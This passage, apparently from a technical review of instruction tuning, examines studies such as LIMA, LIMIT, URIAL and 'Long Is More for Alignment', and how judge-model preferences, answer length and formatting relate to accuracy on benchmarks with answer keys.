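The crowd workers judged replies to 255 open requests, but the answer keys covered other questions, so nobody marked the same answers for both preference and correctness. When the researchers reviewed 50 requests from the ShareGPT conversations, the largest group, about 31%, asked for a piece of writing. If the test requests were similar, a weaker model might have been about as useful as ChatGPT on many of them, and part of the 70% would be deserved. Experts could have judged the same pairs to help estimate how much, but all the human judges were crowd workers. The researchers also did not correct the ratings for length.

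Some of the improvement was certainly in substance. The untuned models often failed to follow instructions, while the imitation models stayed on task. Broad imitation also made the models less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model produces offensive text, because they learned to decline the way ChatGPT does.

The first version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) concluded in its abstract that "model imitation is a false promise". The abstract of the 2024 conference version gives more weight to the benefits, saying that imitation can help models follow instructions and avoid toxic answers but falls short in many other ways.

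The study is also weaker evidence against small-data tuning than its title suggests. The full broad dataset had close to 90,000 examples. Even 20 million tokens, the smallest amount in the style table, would be about 12,000 average-length examples. The 6,000 trivia questions do fall within the small-data range, and training on them worked.

The comparison with ChatGPT is uncertain because OpenAI's training data may have included some of the test questions. The researchers also tried only the simplest kind of imitation, in which a model learns from finished answers. They acknowledge that ChatGPT could instead give feedback on the imitation model's own answers, or that choosing examples more cleverly might help.

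### Imitation with stronger base models

Experiments on newer models support the claim that models learn style quickly. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama 3, Llama 2 and Mistral base models on up to about 10,000 task-specific examples. With Llama 3, formatting stopped improving after about 100 maths problems or multi-step questions. Reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added the remaining examples, up to 7,500 for maths. Accuracy followed a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied it by about the same factor.

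This agrees with the success of targeted imitation but counts against the broader view that tuning adds only style. Better base models also performed better at every amount of data. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) gives a similar result for Qwen2.5 models tuned on the same 1,000 reasoning examples. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 43% on the MATH benchmark, and the one with 32 billion scored 87%.

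*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) extends this division to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model's own attempts when they succeed. A few examples were enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

Since 2025, imitation on a much larger scale has produced large gains in maths. The training data now usually includes the teacher model's working as well as its final answers. DeepSeek tuned six Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 such examples (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 69.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult school maths contest marked on final answers.

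In its own experiment, Thinking Machines tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 examples and reached 60%. It estimated that reaching 70% the same way would take about 2 million examples. Gudibande and colleagues wrote in 2023 that closing the gap would require either better base models or an "unwieldy amount of imitation data", and the later successes used both. Thinking Machines also found a more efficient way to reach 70%, in which the teacher scored every token of the smaller model's own attempts on about 77,000 more prompts.

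Training on worked solutions can help even a small model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored under 1% on GSM8K before tuning and 3% after training on questions with bare answers. After training on worked solutions from recent GPT, Claude or Gemini models, it scored 52–55%. On the harder MATH benchmark, it scored 11% after training on bare answers and only 12–16% after training on worked solutions.

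Factual recall hasn't improved in the same way. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared five models tuned on a stronger model's reasoning with the versions they started from. All five had lower average scores on two tests of factual questions, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which did so well on AIME, dropped from 64.3% to 58.6% on one of the two, a trivia test. Four models that had also gone through reinforcement learning improved on both tests, so learning to reason doesn't always reduce factual recall.

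Training a model to write long, detailed answers can itself lead it to invent facts. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and found that some of its answers began correctly but continued with invented details. When they had GPT-4 shorten the training answers, the resulting model invented less, according to four expert reviewers. Its answers also had less depth, and on subjects the model had learned, the longer version could be better.

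The experts also traced many of the invented phrases to training examples on related subjects. When asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one model reused wording from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. In a sample of 1,000 invented phrases, the experts linked 87% to such examples. The figure was 14% for models tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

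Even grading with an answer key can fail to reveal this problem if only the final answer is checked. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the already instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B on medical explanations by DeepSeek-V3.2. Its accuracy on US medical licensing questions rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when they took the most common of 64 answers to each question. But a judge model found factual errors in 50.3% of the steps in its explanations, up from 30.6% before this training. The rate in DeepSeek-V3.2's own explanations was 17.3%.

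The judge model had instructions to ignore tone and fluency, and the increase remained when the researchers rewrote the steps in a different tone. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found errors in 27.4% of those from before tuning and 40.7% of those from after. Even on questions the model got right both before and after tuning, the error rate in its explanations rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

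A stronger starting model reduced the damage, but the error rate of Qwen3-32B still rose from 22.8% to 30.6%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the risk is greatest when a model can imitate an expert's explanation without having the knowledge to get each claim right, and when the final answer does little to constrain the explanation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations closely tied to the answers, errors didn't increase. Mistral-7B began with much less medical ability, and its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 67.6% while its error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%.

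## LIMA: preferred answers and task accuracy

Gudibande and colleagues tuned most of their models on tens of thousands of examples, so the poor test scores don't show how well a model can do with a thousand. LIMA is the best-known model tuned on so few. When Zhou and colleagues announced it in May 2023, they reported which answers judges preferred, but no scores on benchmarks with answer keys. Other researchers have since tuned different base models on LIMA's training set and tested them on such benchmarks.

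### A thousand answers in one style

Zhou and colleagues started from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. They wanted training questions on many subjects, with answers that all read as if the same helpful assistant had written them. They removed Stack Exchange answers that were short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They took links and images out of the remaining answers but kept lists and code. In wikiHow articles, they changed the opening "This article" to "The following answer". When writing answers themselves, they often began by acknowledging the question, because early experiments suggested that a consistent format improved the model.

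Of the 300 test prompts, 70 came from a Reddit forum and one group of the paper's authors wrote the other 230. Another group had written some of the training prompts, and the paper acknowledges "significant contact" between the two groups. The test therefore probably suited LIMA better than questions from strangers would have. The researchers examined 50 test prompts and found that 43 had a training example in a related format, such as a request for advice or a letter.

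Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer to each prompt with another model's. They were told to imagine needing help from a "super-intelligent AI assistant" and to choose the answer that best met their needs, or to say that neither was significantly better. GPT-4 then judged the answers using the same instructions. The table shows the share of prompts on which LIMA won, tied and lost.

| Rival | People: win / tie / loss | GPT-4: win / tie / loss |
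|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% / 25% / 57% | 19% / 15% / 66% |
| Claude | 24% / 22% / 54% | 14% / 23% / 63% |
| Bard, Google's chatbot | 33% / 25% / 42% | 27% / 26% / 47% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% / 21% / 35% | 54% / 23% / 23% |
| Alpaca-65B | 53% / 21% / 26% | 64% / 19% / 17% |

The comparison with Alpaca-65B is the most informative about training data, because Zhou and colleagues made both models from the same LLaMA, tuning Alpaca-65B on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. LIMA won about twice as often as it lost, with a fiftieth of the data. But LIMA's examples had much longer answers than Alpaca's, and the researchers didn't check how much of the advantage came from length. In the later paper *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a model tuned on Alpaca's thousand longest examples beat one tuned on LIMA's data by 46.3% to 28.3%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

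GPT-4 favored LIMA over Alpaca-65B and text-davinci-003 by wider margins than people did. Length bias could explain this, but LIMA also lost to the three stronger models by wider margins when GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4 may instead have distinguished more sharply between good and bad answers.

### The 43% figure against GPT-4

LIMA's best-known result is that people found its answers equivalent or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That figure includes 25% ties, so people preferred LIMA's answers in only 18% of cases and GPT-4's in the other 57%. Without ties, LIMA's win rate is 24%.

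The 43% figure counts ties as well as wins, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. If they tied on 25% of prompts, each would win 37.5% and be "equivalent or preferred" in 62.5% of cases. The 58% that Zhou and colleagues report against Bard was a narrow defeat for LIMA, which won 33% of the comparisons while Bard won 42%. Against text-davinci-003, LIMA's 65% was a modest victory.

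A tie could mean that both answers were excellent, that both were poor, or that one was only slightly better. Zhou and colleagues also graded LIMA's answers to 50 prompts themselves. They rated half of them excellent and another 38% acceptable, while 12% failed to meet the request. This suggests that many of the ties were between two decent answers, although they didn't grade GPT-4's answers in the same way.

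The 43% figure shows that people were often satisfied with a lightly tuned model on open-ended requests. It doesn't mean that LIMA had 43% of GPT-4's ability, or that it would match GPT-4 on 43% of maths or coding problems. The crowd workers weren't instructed to check facts. The figure also has a sampling margin of error of about six percentage points.

### A grading scale that rewarded headings

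A separate set of experiments supports LIMA's claim that adding more examples does little. Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 to 32,000 Stack Exchange examples and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The grades didn't improve as the training set grew.

Zhou and colleagues print the judge's full instructions, which reserve the top grade for answers that explicitly use headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A 5 already requires a clear, complete and detailed answer with insightful explanations. None of the six grade descriptions mentions whether the answer is true. A model tuned on a larger set could therefore have made fewer mistakes without earning a higher grade. Feuer and colleagues later found that larger tuning sets did help on SOS-Bench, which relies on answer keys.

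The grades had plenty of room to rise, since even the better models averaged below 4. A model tuned on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers averaged 3.83, compared with 3.33 for one tuned on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to quality, but their filters also selected for length and style, so some of the half-point gain may come from the judge giving higher grades to that length and style.

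As tuning went on, LIMA got worse on the usual measure of training progress, predicting text it hadn't seen (here, Stack Exchange answers), while ChatGPT's grades for LIMA's own answers rose. The researchers therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside. This was sensible for a chatbot, but it meant that people's impressions of the answers shaped the model before the main comparison began.

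### MPT models under two kinds of marking

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tested whether models tuned on LIMA's training set would also do well on benchmarks with answer keys. They tuned each of two open base models from MosaicML, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, for comparison, on its own larger MosaicML set, called Instruct. The Instruct set for MPT-7B had 59,300 examples, many of them trivia-like questions with short answers. The one for MPT-30B had 56,200, including many reading-comprehension exercises and maths problems.

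The researchers tested the models on 34 benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, language, symbolic problems and reading comprehension. They also had GPT-4 compare answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts. Tuning on LIMA raised the base models' benchmark scores, but tuning on Instruct raised them more. GPT-4 nevertheless preferred the answers from the models tuned on LIMA to those from the models tuned on Instruct, as the table shows.

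| Model | Instruct examples used | Better on the benchmarks | GPT-4 preferred the LIMA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 5,000 | Instruct | 59.1% |
| MPT-7B | 59,300 | Instruct | 54.7% |
| MPT-30B | 1,000 | Instruct | 79.5% |
| MPT-30B | 56,200 | Instruct | 60.7% |

LIMA's test prompts suit a model trained on LIMA's examples, so Jha and colleagues repeated the comparison on 300 prompts from the larger model's Instruct set. GPT-4 still preferred the models tuned on LIMA. Those models tended to write longer answers with more bullet points. The researchers didn't analyze length, and they acknowledge that GPT-4 may simply prefer longer answers. They also required GPT-4 to choose a winner even when two answers were equally good.

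On the benchmarks, models tuned on a small random sample of Instruct did as well as those tuned on the full set. For MPT-30B, 1,000 examples were enough to match the full 56,200. But when GPT-4 compared each model with the LIMA version, the model tuned on the sample won only 20.5% of comparisons, while the one tuned on the full set won 39.3%. More data thus raised the win rate but not the benchmark scores, although one might expect the reverse if small sets taught only style. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

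The researchers then combined LIMA's examples with the small Instruct samples. Both resulting models scored close to the full Instruct versions on the benchmarks. GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model, tuned on 6,000 examples in total, to the LIMA version 65.1% of the time. It preferred the 30-billion-parameter model, tuned on 2,000, 46.7% of the time. This is one of the better results for small-data tuning, because a few thousand suitable examples were enough to do well on both the benchmarks and GPT-4's comparisons.

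### Wrong maths answers that GPT-4o preferred

Raghavendra and colleagues found a much larger conflict between preference and accuracy. They tuned Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples, then tuned fresh copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either GSM8K's grade-school maths or SubQA's two-step questions. One SubQA question asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model has to identify Shirley Temple and then recall that she was Chief of Protocol.

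GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, compared the two models' answers using LIMA's instructions for judges.

| Task | Accuracy: LIMA model | Accuracy: task model | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

The printed GSM8K verdicts add up to 98.8%, but the missing 1.2% is too small to affect the result. The maths model solved more than three times as many problems, but GPT-4o almost never preferred its answer.

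Both models were wrong on at least 38.8% of problems, even if they never solved the same one, so the judge had no correct answer to choose in those cases. But GPT-4o must also have often preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The maths model alone was right on at least 31.8% of problems, the difference between the two accuracy scores, yet GPT-4o failed to choose the LIMA model on just 15.6%. Even if all of those cases fell within the 31.8%, GPT-4o chose a wrong answer from the LIMA model over a right one on at least 16.2% of problems, or more than 200 of the 1,319 in the test.

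This calculation assumes that the accuracy scores and the verdicts refer to the same answers. The LIMA model's reported accuracy may also be too low, because a program searched each answer for the final number and only the maths model had learned to put it after a fixed marker. Still, GPT-4o must have chosen some wrong answers over right ones unless the LIMA model's true accuracy was above 30.9%, more than twice the reported figure.

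### The judge's instructions and the maths model's format

Under LIMA's instructions, the judge picks the answer that best meets the user's needs, but the maths model's answers weren't designed to please a user. Its training examples split each problem into short questions, answered each with a line of arithmetic, and ended with four hash signs and a number. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer ends "#### 72". The LIMA model had learned to write like an assistant. GPT-4o could reasonably have found the maths model's format unhelpful, although a wrong answer to a maths problem doesn't help the user either, even if it is well presented.

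The results on SubQA fit this explanation. There, the task model learned to write "Let's answer this step-by-step" and to end with a sentence stating the final answer. This is closer to how an assistant would reply, and GPT-4o preferred it by 57% to 20%. But the SubQA test had only 100 questions, and the tasks differ in more than answer format.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4o preferred the SubQA model because it was more accurate. The model won 57% of the comparisons but answered only 36% of the questions correctly, so it won at least 21% of the comparisons with a wrong answer. GPT-4o also graded accuracy on this task, but for that it was given the correct answers.

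GPT-4o should have been able to solve most of the maths problems, since the older GPT-4 solved 93.25% of GSM8K according to *GSM-Plus* (2024). But Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded some basic maths problems it could solve. Giving it a reference answer cut its failure rate from 70% to 15%. When they instead asked it to solve the problem first, it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was judging.

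*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) asked judge models directly which maths answers were correct. When exactly one of two answers was right, the best judge on each benchmark identified it 78% of the time on GSM8K and 62% on the harder MATH. If GPT-4o had been picking correct answers with 78% success, it would have chosen the maths model on about a quarter of all the problems. It chose that model on about three. Mistakes in identifying correct answers therefore can't explain the verdicts alone, so GPT-4o was probably judging mainly by something other than correctness.

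Judges from 2026 are better at marking correctness when asked to. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best small judge models reached 92–98% accuracy on maths. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that judges marked accuracy correctly about 96–97% of the time with either brief or detailed instructions, but only 62–66% of the time on ambiguous cases. Neither result shows which answers these models would prefer under LIMA's instructions.

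Raghavendra and colleagues could have tested the effect of format by rewriting the maths model's solutions in ordinary prose, or by asking GPT-4o to choose the correct answer. They did neither, so the 84.4% figure is good evidence that asking a judge which answer it prefers can fail to measure accuracy, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o couldn't tell which answers were right.

### How accuracy grew with more examples

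The same researchers found that format errors level off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors keep falling. Someone who glanced at the answers after 100 examples might therefore think that the model had learned the task. The finding depends on GPT-4o's judgement, as it was used to check each wrong answer separately for format and reasoning errors, and for arithmetic errors in maths.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the total number of mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors. This correlation adds little evidence, because GPT-4o looked for reasoning errors only in answers that were already wrong, so reasoning errors would tend to fall as total mistakes fell. The researchers also compared only four versions of each model. The two kinds of error stopped falling at different points, which is better evidence that the model learned format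 first.

The power law they fitted to accuracy has this form:

accuracy = a × D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives about 36% accuracy after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/7.66), or about 1.09.

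The benefit of more data varied by task. For the same model on coding, b is 23.43, so doubling the data raises accuracy by only about 3% of its previous value. Results were similar when the researchers tuned the model on Dolly, a set of general instructions, and tested it on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey instructions. LIMA's claim that a small set is nearly enough therefore holds up better for these tasks than for maths.

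Tuning on LIMA can also make answers more accurate. In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues gave models a news item from after their training data ended and asked a question that needed one further step. For example, one item might name the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023, and the question would ask who that artist's father was. The base model answered 34% of the questions correctly, and a version tuned on LIMA answered 48%. A version tuned on multi-step questions reached 71%, though it had 2,700 training examples.

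Whether such results refute LIMA's theory depends on what counts as acquiring an ability in pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues, took advantage of the original theory's vague wording. It proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the model's help. By this measure, pretraining has supplied most of what the task requires if it makes that program much shorter, even if the model needs thousands of examples to perform well. In the paper's experiments, training after pretraining made the programs far shorter again. This definition makes the theory easier to test, but it doesn't make judges' preferences a better measure of accuracy.

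### Three examples and no training

If tuning mainly teaches style, a few well-chosen examples in the prompt might have the same effect without any training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first had a tuned Llama 2 model write answers, then checked how the untuned base model would have ranked each token. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the large differences were in words such as "However" and "Thank", which affect the tone or structure of an answer.

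This supports the idea that the base model already has much of the knowledge it needs. But the base model was always given the text the tuned model had written so far, so it never had to start an answer or recover from its own mistakes. A small share of tokens can also determine whether an answer is right, as when changing one number in a maths solution makes the result wrong.

Lin and colleagues then put three fixed examples and general instructions before each request, a method they called URIAL. They wrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, often a numbered list, and a closing summary. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 requests for five qualities, including factuality and depth. ChatGPT scored the answers to another 200 requests for safety.

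| Model | Method | Average score | Factuality | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Plain examples in the prompt | 3.18 | 3.56 | 87 |
| Llama 2 7B | URIAL | 4.33 | 4.16 | 200 |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta's tuned version | 4.47 | 4.26 | 247 |
| Mistral 7B | URIAL | 4.63 | 4.50 | 186 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral's tuned version | 4.44 | 4.29 | 155 |
| Llama 2 70B | URIAL | 4.74 | 4.65 | 171 |
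| Llama 2 70B | Meta's tuned version | 4.67 | 4.54 | 258 |

With the two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the developers' own tuned versions. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's tuned 70-billion-parameter model wrote much longer answers and scored lower. Moving from plain examples to URIAL also raised Llama 2 7B's factuality score from 3.56 to 4.16, although the model's parameters, and so its stored knowledge, stayed the same. The new prompt may have helped the model use that knowledge, or GPT-4 may have given higher factuality scores to answers that were fuller and better presented.

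Lin and colleagues found that the open models, including those using URIAL, remained weak at coding and maths, and they don't recommend URIAL as a replacement for tuning in every case. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models using MT-Bench and reported separate scores for the first answer and the follow-up.

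| Base model | URIAL: first / second answer | Developer's tuned version: first / second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 5.86 | 7.31 / 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 / 4.65 | 8.29 / 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

On first answers, URIAL still scored higher than the tuned versions of two models from the original study, but it scored much lower with most of the newer models. On second answers, it scored lower than the tuned version for every model, probably partly because its examples all had only one turn. Extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44, though the official tuned version scored 7.73. LIMA had a similar weakness, and Zhou and colleagues found that adding 30 example conversations raised its share of excellent replies from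 45.2% to 76.1%.

Some of URIAL's success also came from the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues had the model always pick the most probable token after a penalty for repetition. With the same settings and no examples, Zhao and colleagues got a first-answer score of 6.61 from Mistral 7B v0.2, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. On AlpacaEval 2.0, URIAL's length-controlled win rate was only 8.2% with Mistral 7B v0.2 and 7.3% with Llama 3.1 8B.

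Zhao and colleagues also compared putting high-quality examples in the prompt with tuning on the same examples. With Mistral, the two methods gave almost identical scores for first answers up to 50 examples, after which tuning did better. With Llama 3.1 8B, tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best score from 20 to 30 examples in the prompt. Tuning was better for second answers with both models, even though none of the training examples included a follow-up request.

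## Selecting the thousand longest answers

Zhou and colleagues picked LIMA's examples by hand. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) instead sorted existing datasets by answer length and kept the 1,000 longest answers, without checking their quality. Judges liked the resulting models. This may be because long answers make good training examples, but models trained on them also tend to write longer answers, and judges might favor the length itself. The researchers recognized this problem and ran several checks, some much more convincing than others.

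### A rule that ignores content

The researchers applied the rule to Alpaca's 52,000 examples and Evol-Instruct's 70,000. Evol-Instruct's instructions are Alpaca's, made more complex over several rounds, and its answers come from ChatGPT. They tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers. For comparison, they tuned fresh copies on LIMA's examples, on all of Alpaca, and on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest AlpaGasus scores.

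GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 1,030 requests from five test sets, judging each pair in both orders. The model tuned on the thousand longest answers won 46.3% of the comparisons against the LIMA model and lost 28.3%, for a win rate of 59% with each tie counted as half a win. The LIMA model here is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while the original has 65 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that long answers contain more to learn and are harder to memorize. In support, they show that training error fell more slowly on the longest answers than on randomly chosen or short ones. But gibberish would also be hard to fit, so the slower fall can't show that the answers are good.

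With Google's PaLM 2 as judge, the model tuned on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers beat one tuned on 1,000 random Alpaca examples by 72.1% to 9.9%. The same comparison with Evol-Instruct was much closer, at 39.7% to 31.2%. On MT-Bench, choosing the longest answers instead of random ones raised the average score from 3.74 to 3.96 out of ten for Alpaca and from 4.03 to 4.27 for Evol-Instruct. A large gap in win rates can evidently accompany a small difference in scores. The model tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples scored 3.74, the same as the one tuned on 1,000 random examples.

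A random baseline tests whether the selection rule helps, but it doesn't isolate length bias, because the randomly selected answers are shorter and also differ in content.

### Win rates and lengths on AlpacaEval 2.0

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other base models and scored all the models on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives raw win rates and, in brackets, the average answer length in characters. The last row shows the results for the thousand longest answers after GPT-3.5 rewrote them.

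| Training set | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74% (586) | 3.42% (450) | 3.90% (556) |
| Top 1,000 by AlpaGasus score | 2.69% (745) | 4.91% (502) | 4.87% (540) |
| LIMA | 2.74% (1,360) | 6.76% (1,197) | 5.64% (1,097) |
| Longest 1,000 | 3.16% (1,810) | 7.13% (937) | 4.80% (1,104) |
| Longest 1,000, rewritten | 6.00% (1,732) | 11.74% (1,170) | 8.44% (1,646) |

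For Llama 2 7B, the longest thousand led LIMA by 0.42 percentage points, or about three of the 805 requests, which is too small a lead to mean much. The LIMA model wrote more than twice as much as the Alpaca model but had the same win rate. However, all these models lost to GPT-4 Turbo almost every time, so length had little room to make a difference.

### How strong the length controls are

Across the five test sets, the longest-answer model and the LIMA model wrote answers of similar average length, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that length wasn't the main reason for the 46.3% result. The AlpacaEval results support this conclusion less, because the longest-answer model wrote a third more than the LIMA model there. The evidence is better with Mistral, where the longest-answer model wrote about a fifth less than the LIMA model and scored slightly higher. With Llama 2 13B, the two models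 wrote equal amounts and the LIMA model scored higher. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 also preferred the LIMA model in direct comparisons at that size.

Models with similar averages can give very different answers. When asked for a five-day Swiss itinerary from Basel, the longest-answer model gave a plausible plan for each day, although it invented a "famous Meierihne cheese". The LIMA model listed "Restaurant St. Jakob" several times and "City Tour" five times on the first day, and never reached day five. A judge should prefer the first answer, whatever its length. If the LIMA model often repeated itself like this, many of the longest-answer model's wins were justified, but partly because the LIMA model's answers were poor.

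Raising the limit on answer length was the weakest check. For the best Llama 2 7B model, the researchers doubled the maximum from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The average answer grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, and the win rate slipped from 7.88% to 7.83%. A higher limit lengthens only the answers that had hit the old one. At roughly four characters a token, those answers were already about 8,000 characters long and could at most double. If one answer in twelve doubled, that would account for the whole increase, and most of those answers had probably failed to stop. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's preference for length began to weaken before 1,000 words. The lack of a reward for making runaway answers longer is therefore little evidence about whether GPT-4 prefers 1,800 characters to 600.

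In another check, the researchers made the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models write about as much as the longest-answer model by blocking the end-of-answer token until the 150th token. Both judges still preferred the longest-answer model, so they were not simply favoring any extra text. But a model that has finished a good 40-token answer and must produce 110 more tokens will tend to repeat itself or drift off topic, so the method may have made the two models' answers worse as well as longer.

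Controlling length through the prompt is fairer, because the model can plan its answer. None of the prompts the researchers tried worked on Llama 2 7B, so they used Mistral. They asked the Alpaca model for a certain number of paragraphs, which brought its answers to an average of 197 tokens, against 184 for the longest-answer model. In the comparison with AlpaGasus, they also told the longest-answer model to use as few words as possible, and its answers averaged 158 tokens, against 143 for AlpaGasus. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 preferred the longest-answer model in both comparisons, including the one with Alpaca, where its answers were slightly shorter.

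This is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the wins over Alpaca and AlpaGasus. It is imperfect because average lengths could match while the lengths within individual pairs differed, and asking for more paragraphs might produce padding. The test did not include the LIMA model.

Using PaLM 2 as a second judge guards against biases specific to GPT-4, but it does little about length bias, which both judges may share.

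When the model was tuned on the rewritten examples, its answers grew shorter after the first few passes through the data, while its AlpacaEval win rate kept rising. These later gains can't have come just from writing more, though the model may have been learning tidier formatting or when to stop.

### The human study and the benchmark scores

The human study compared the longest-answer model with the Alpaca model on 100 requests and collected 425 choices. The longest-answer model had an overall win rate of 71.0%. Participants could declare a tie, but Zhao and colleagues report only the win rate.

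People were instructed to judge relevance and helpfulness and to ignore length and an engaging tone. They may not manage that, and on AlpacaEval the model tuned on the longest answers wrote three times as much as the Alpaca model. One request in the study was to make a slide introducing Cantonese. Neither answer was quite a slide. One described where people speak Cantonese and how many do, while the other proposed a title, a map of China and a light blue background. People could have voted for the longer answer because of its facts or its length.

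The study shows that people preferred the longest thousand to the full Alpaca set. It did not include LIMA, so it provides no human support for the result against LIMA.

Length can't inflate scores on multiple-choice tests. The researchers averaged scores on four of them: ARC (school science), MMLU, Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (whether a model favors true answers over popular misconceptions). They left out a maths test because every model did badly on it, and another test because some of its wikiHow articles were also in LIMA's training set.

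Untuned Llama 2 7B averaged 53.1% on the tests with answer keys. Tuning it on the thousand longest answers or on AlpaGasus's top thousand raised the average by about one point, tuning on LIMA raised it to 55.9%, and tuning on the rewritten version of the longest answers raised it to 56.4%. Before the rewriting, the model tuned on the longest answers scored almost two points lower than the one tuned on LIMA, even though GPT-4 preferred its responses.

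About four-fifths of the rewritten set's average gain came from TruthfulQA, where its score rose from 39.0% to 49.6%. ARC rose by almost four points and MMLU by 0.3, while Winogrande fell by 1.3. These results are a good sign that tuning on long answers did no general harm, and TruthfulQA may have improved for a worthwhile reason, but they don't explain why judges preferred the answers on open-ended requests.

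The prompt test and the human study together make a reasonable case that the thousand longest answers are better training data than Alpaca as a whole. The evidence that they are better than LIMA is weaker, and the result reverses with Llama 2 13B. Zhao and colleagues overstate their findings when they call these checks conclusive evidence against length bias.

### What rewriting changed

To improve the longest answers, the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify flaws in each one's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, detail and structure. They then prompted it to write a better answer with the same content, suggesting that it adjust the level of detail, add bullet points or use "comprehensive words".

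Tuning Llama 2 7B on the rewritten answers raised its win rate from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its average answer shrank from 1,810 to 1,732 characters. A judge that scored only on length would have rated the new model slightly lower. The same step applied to Evol-Instruct's thousand longest answers gives stronger evidence that length alone does not explain the gains, because the win rate rose from 4.09% to 5.12% even though the answers became almost a third shorter.

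Length could have contributed to the other two base models' gains, since Mistral's answers were 25% longer after rewriting and Llama 2 13B's were 49% longer. Averaged over all three base models, the models tuned on the rewritten set won 59.9% of direct comparisons with the LIMA models and lost 20.2%.

Something besides length must have helped in the two cases where answers didn't get longer, but the experiment can't separate formatting from quality, because GPT-3.5 could add bullet points, correct a mistake and fill in a missing step in the same rewrite. Better layout alone could plausibly account for a gain of this size, given the preference for markdown that Soumik found in most newer judges. Rewriting also changed the teacher, since text-davinci-003 had written Alpaca's original answers. Scores on the multiple-choice tests rose by about two points, which suggests that layout wasn't the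 only cause of the improvement.

A more informative experiment would compare a model tuned on answers rewritten only in layout with one tuned on answers rewritten only in content. Stripping the formatting from the tuned models' answers before judging them would also help.

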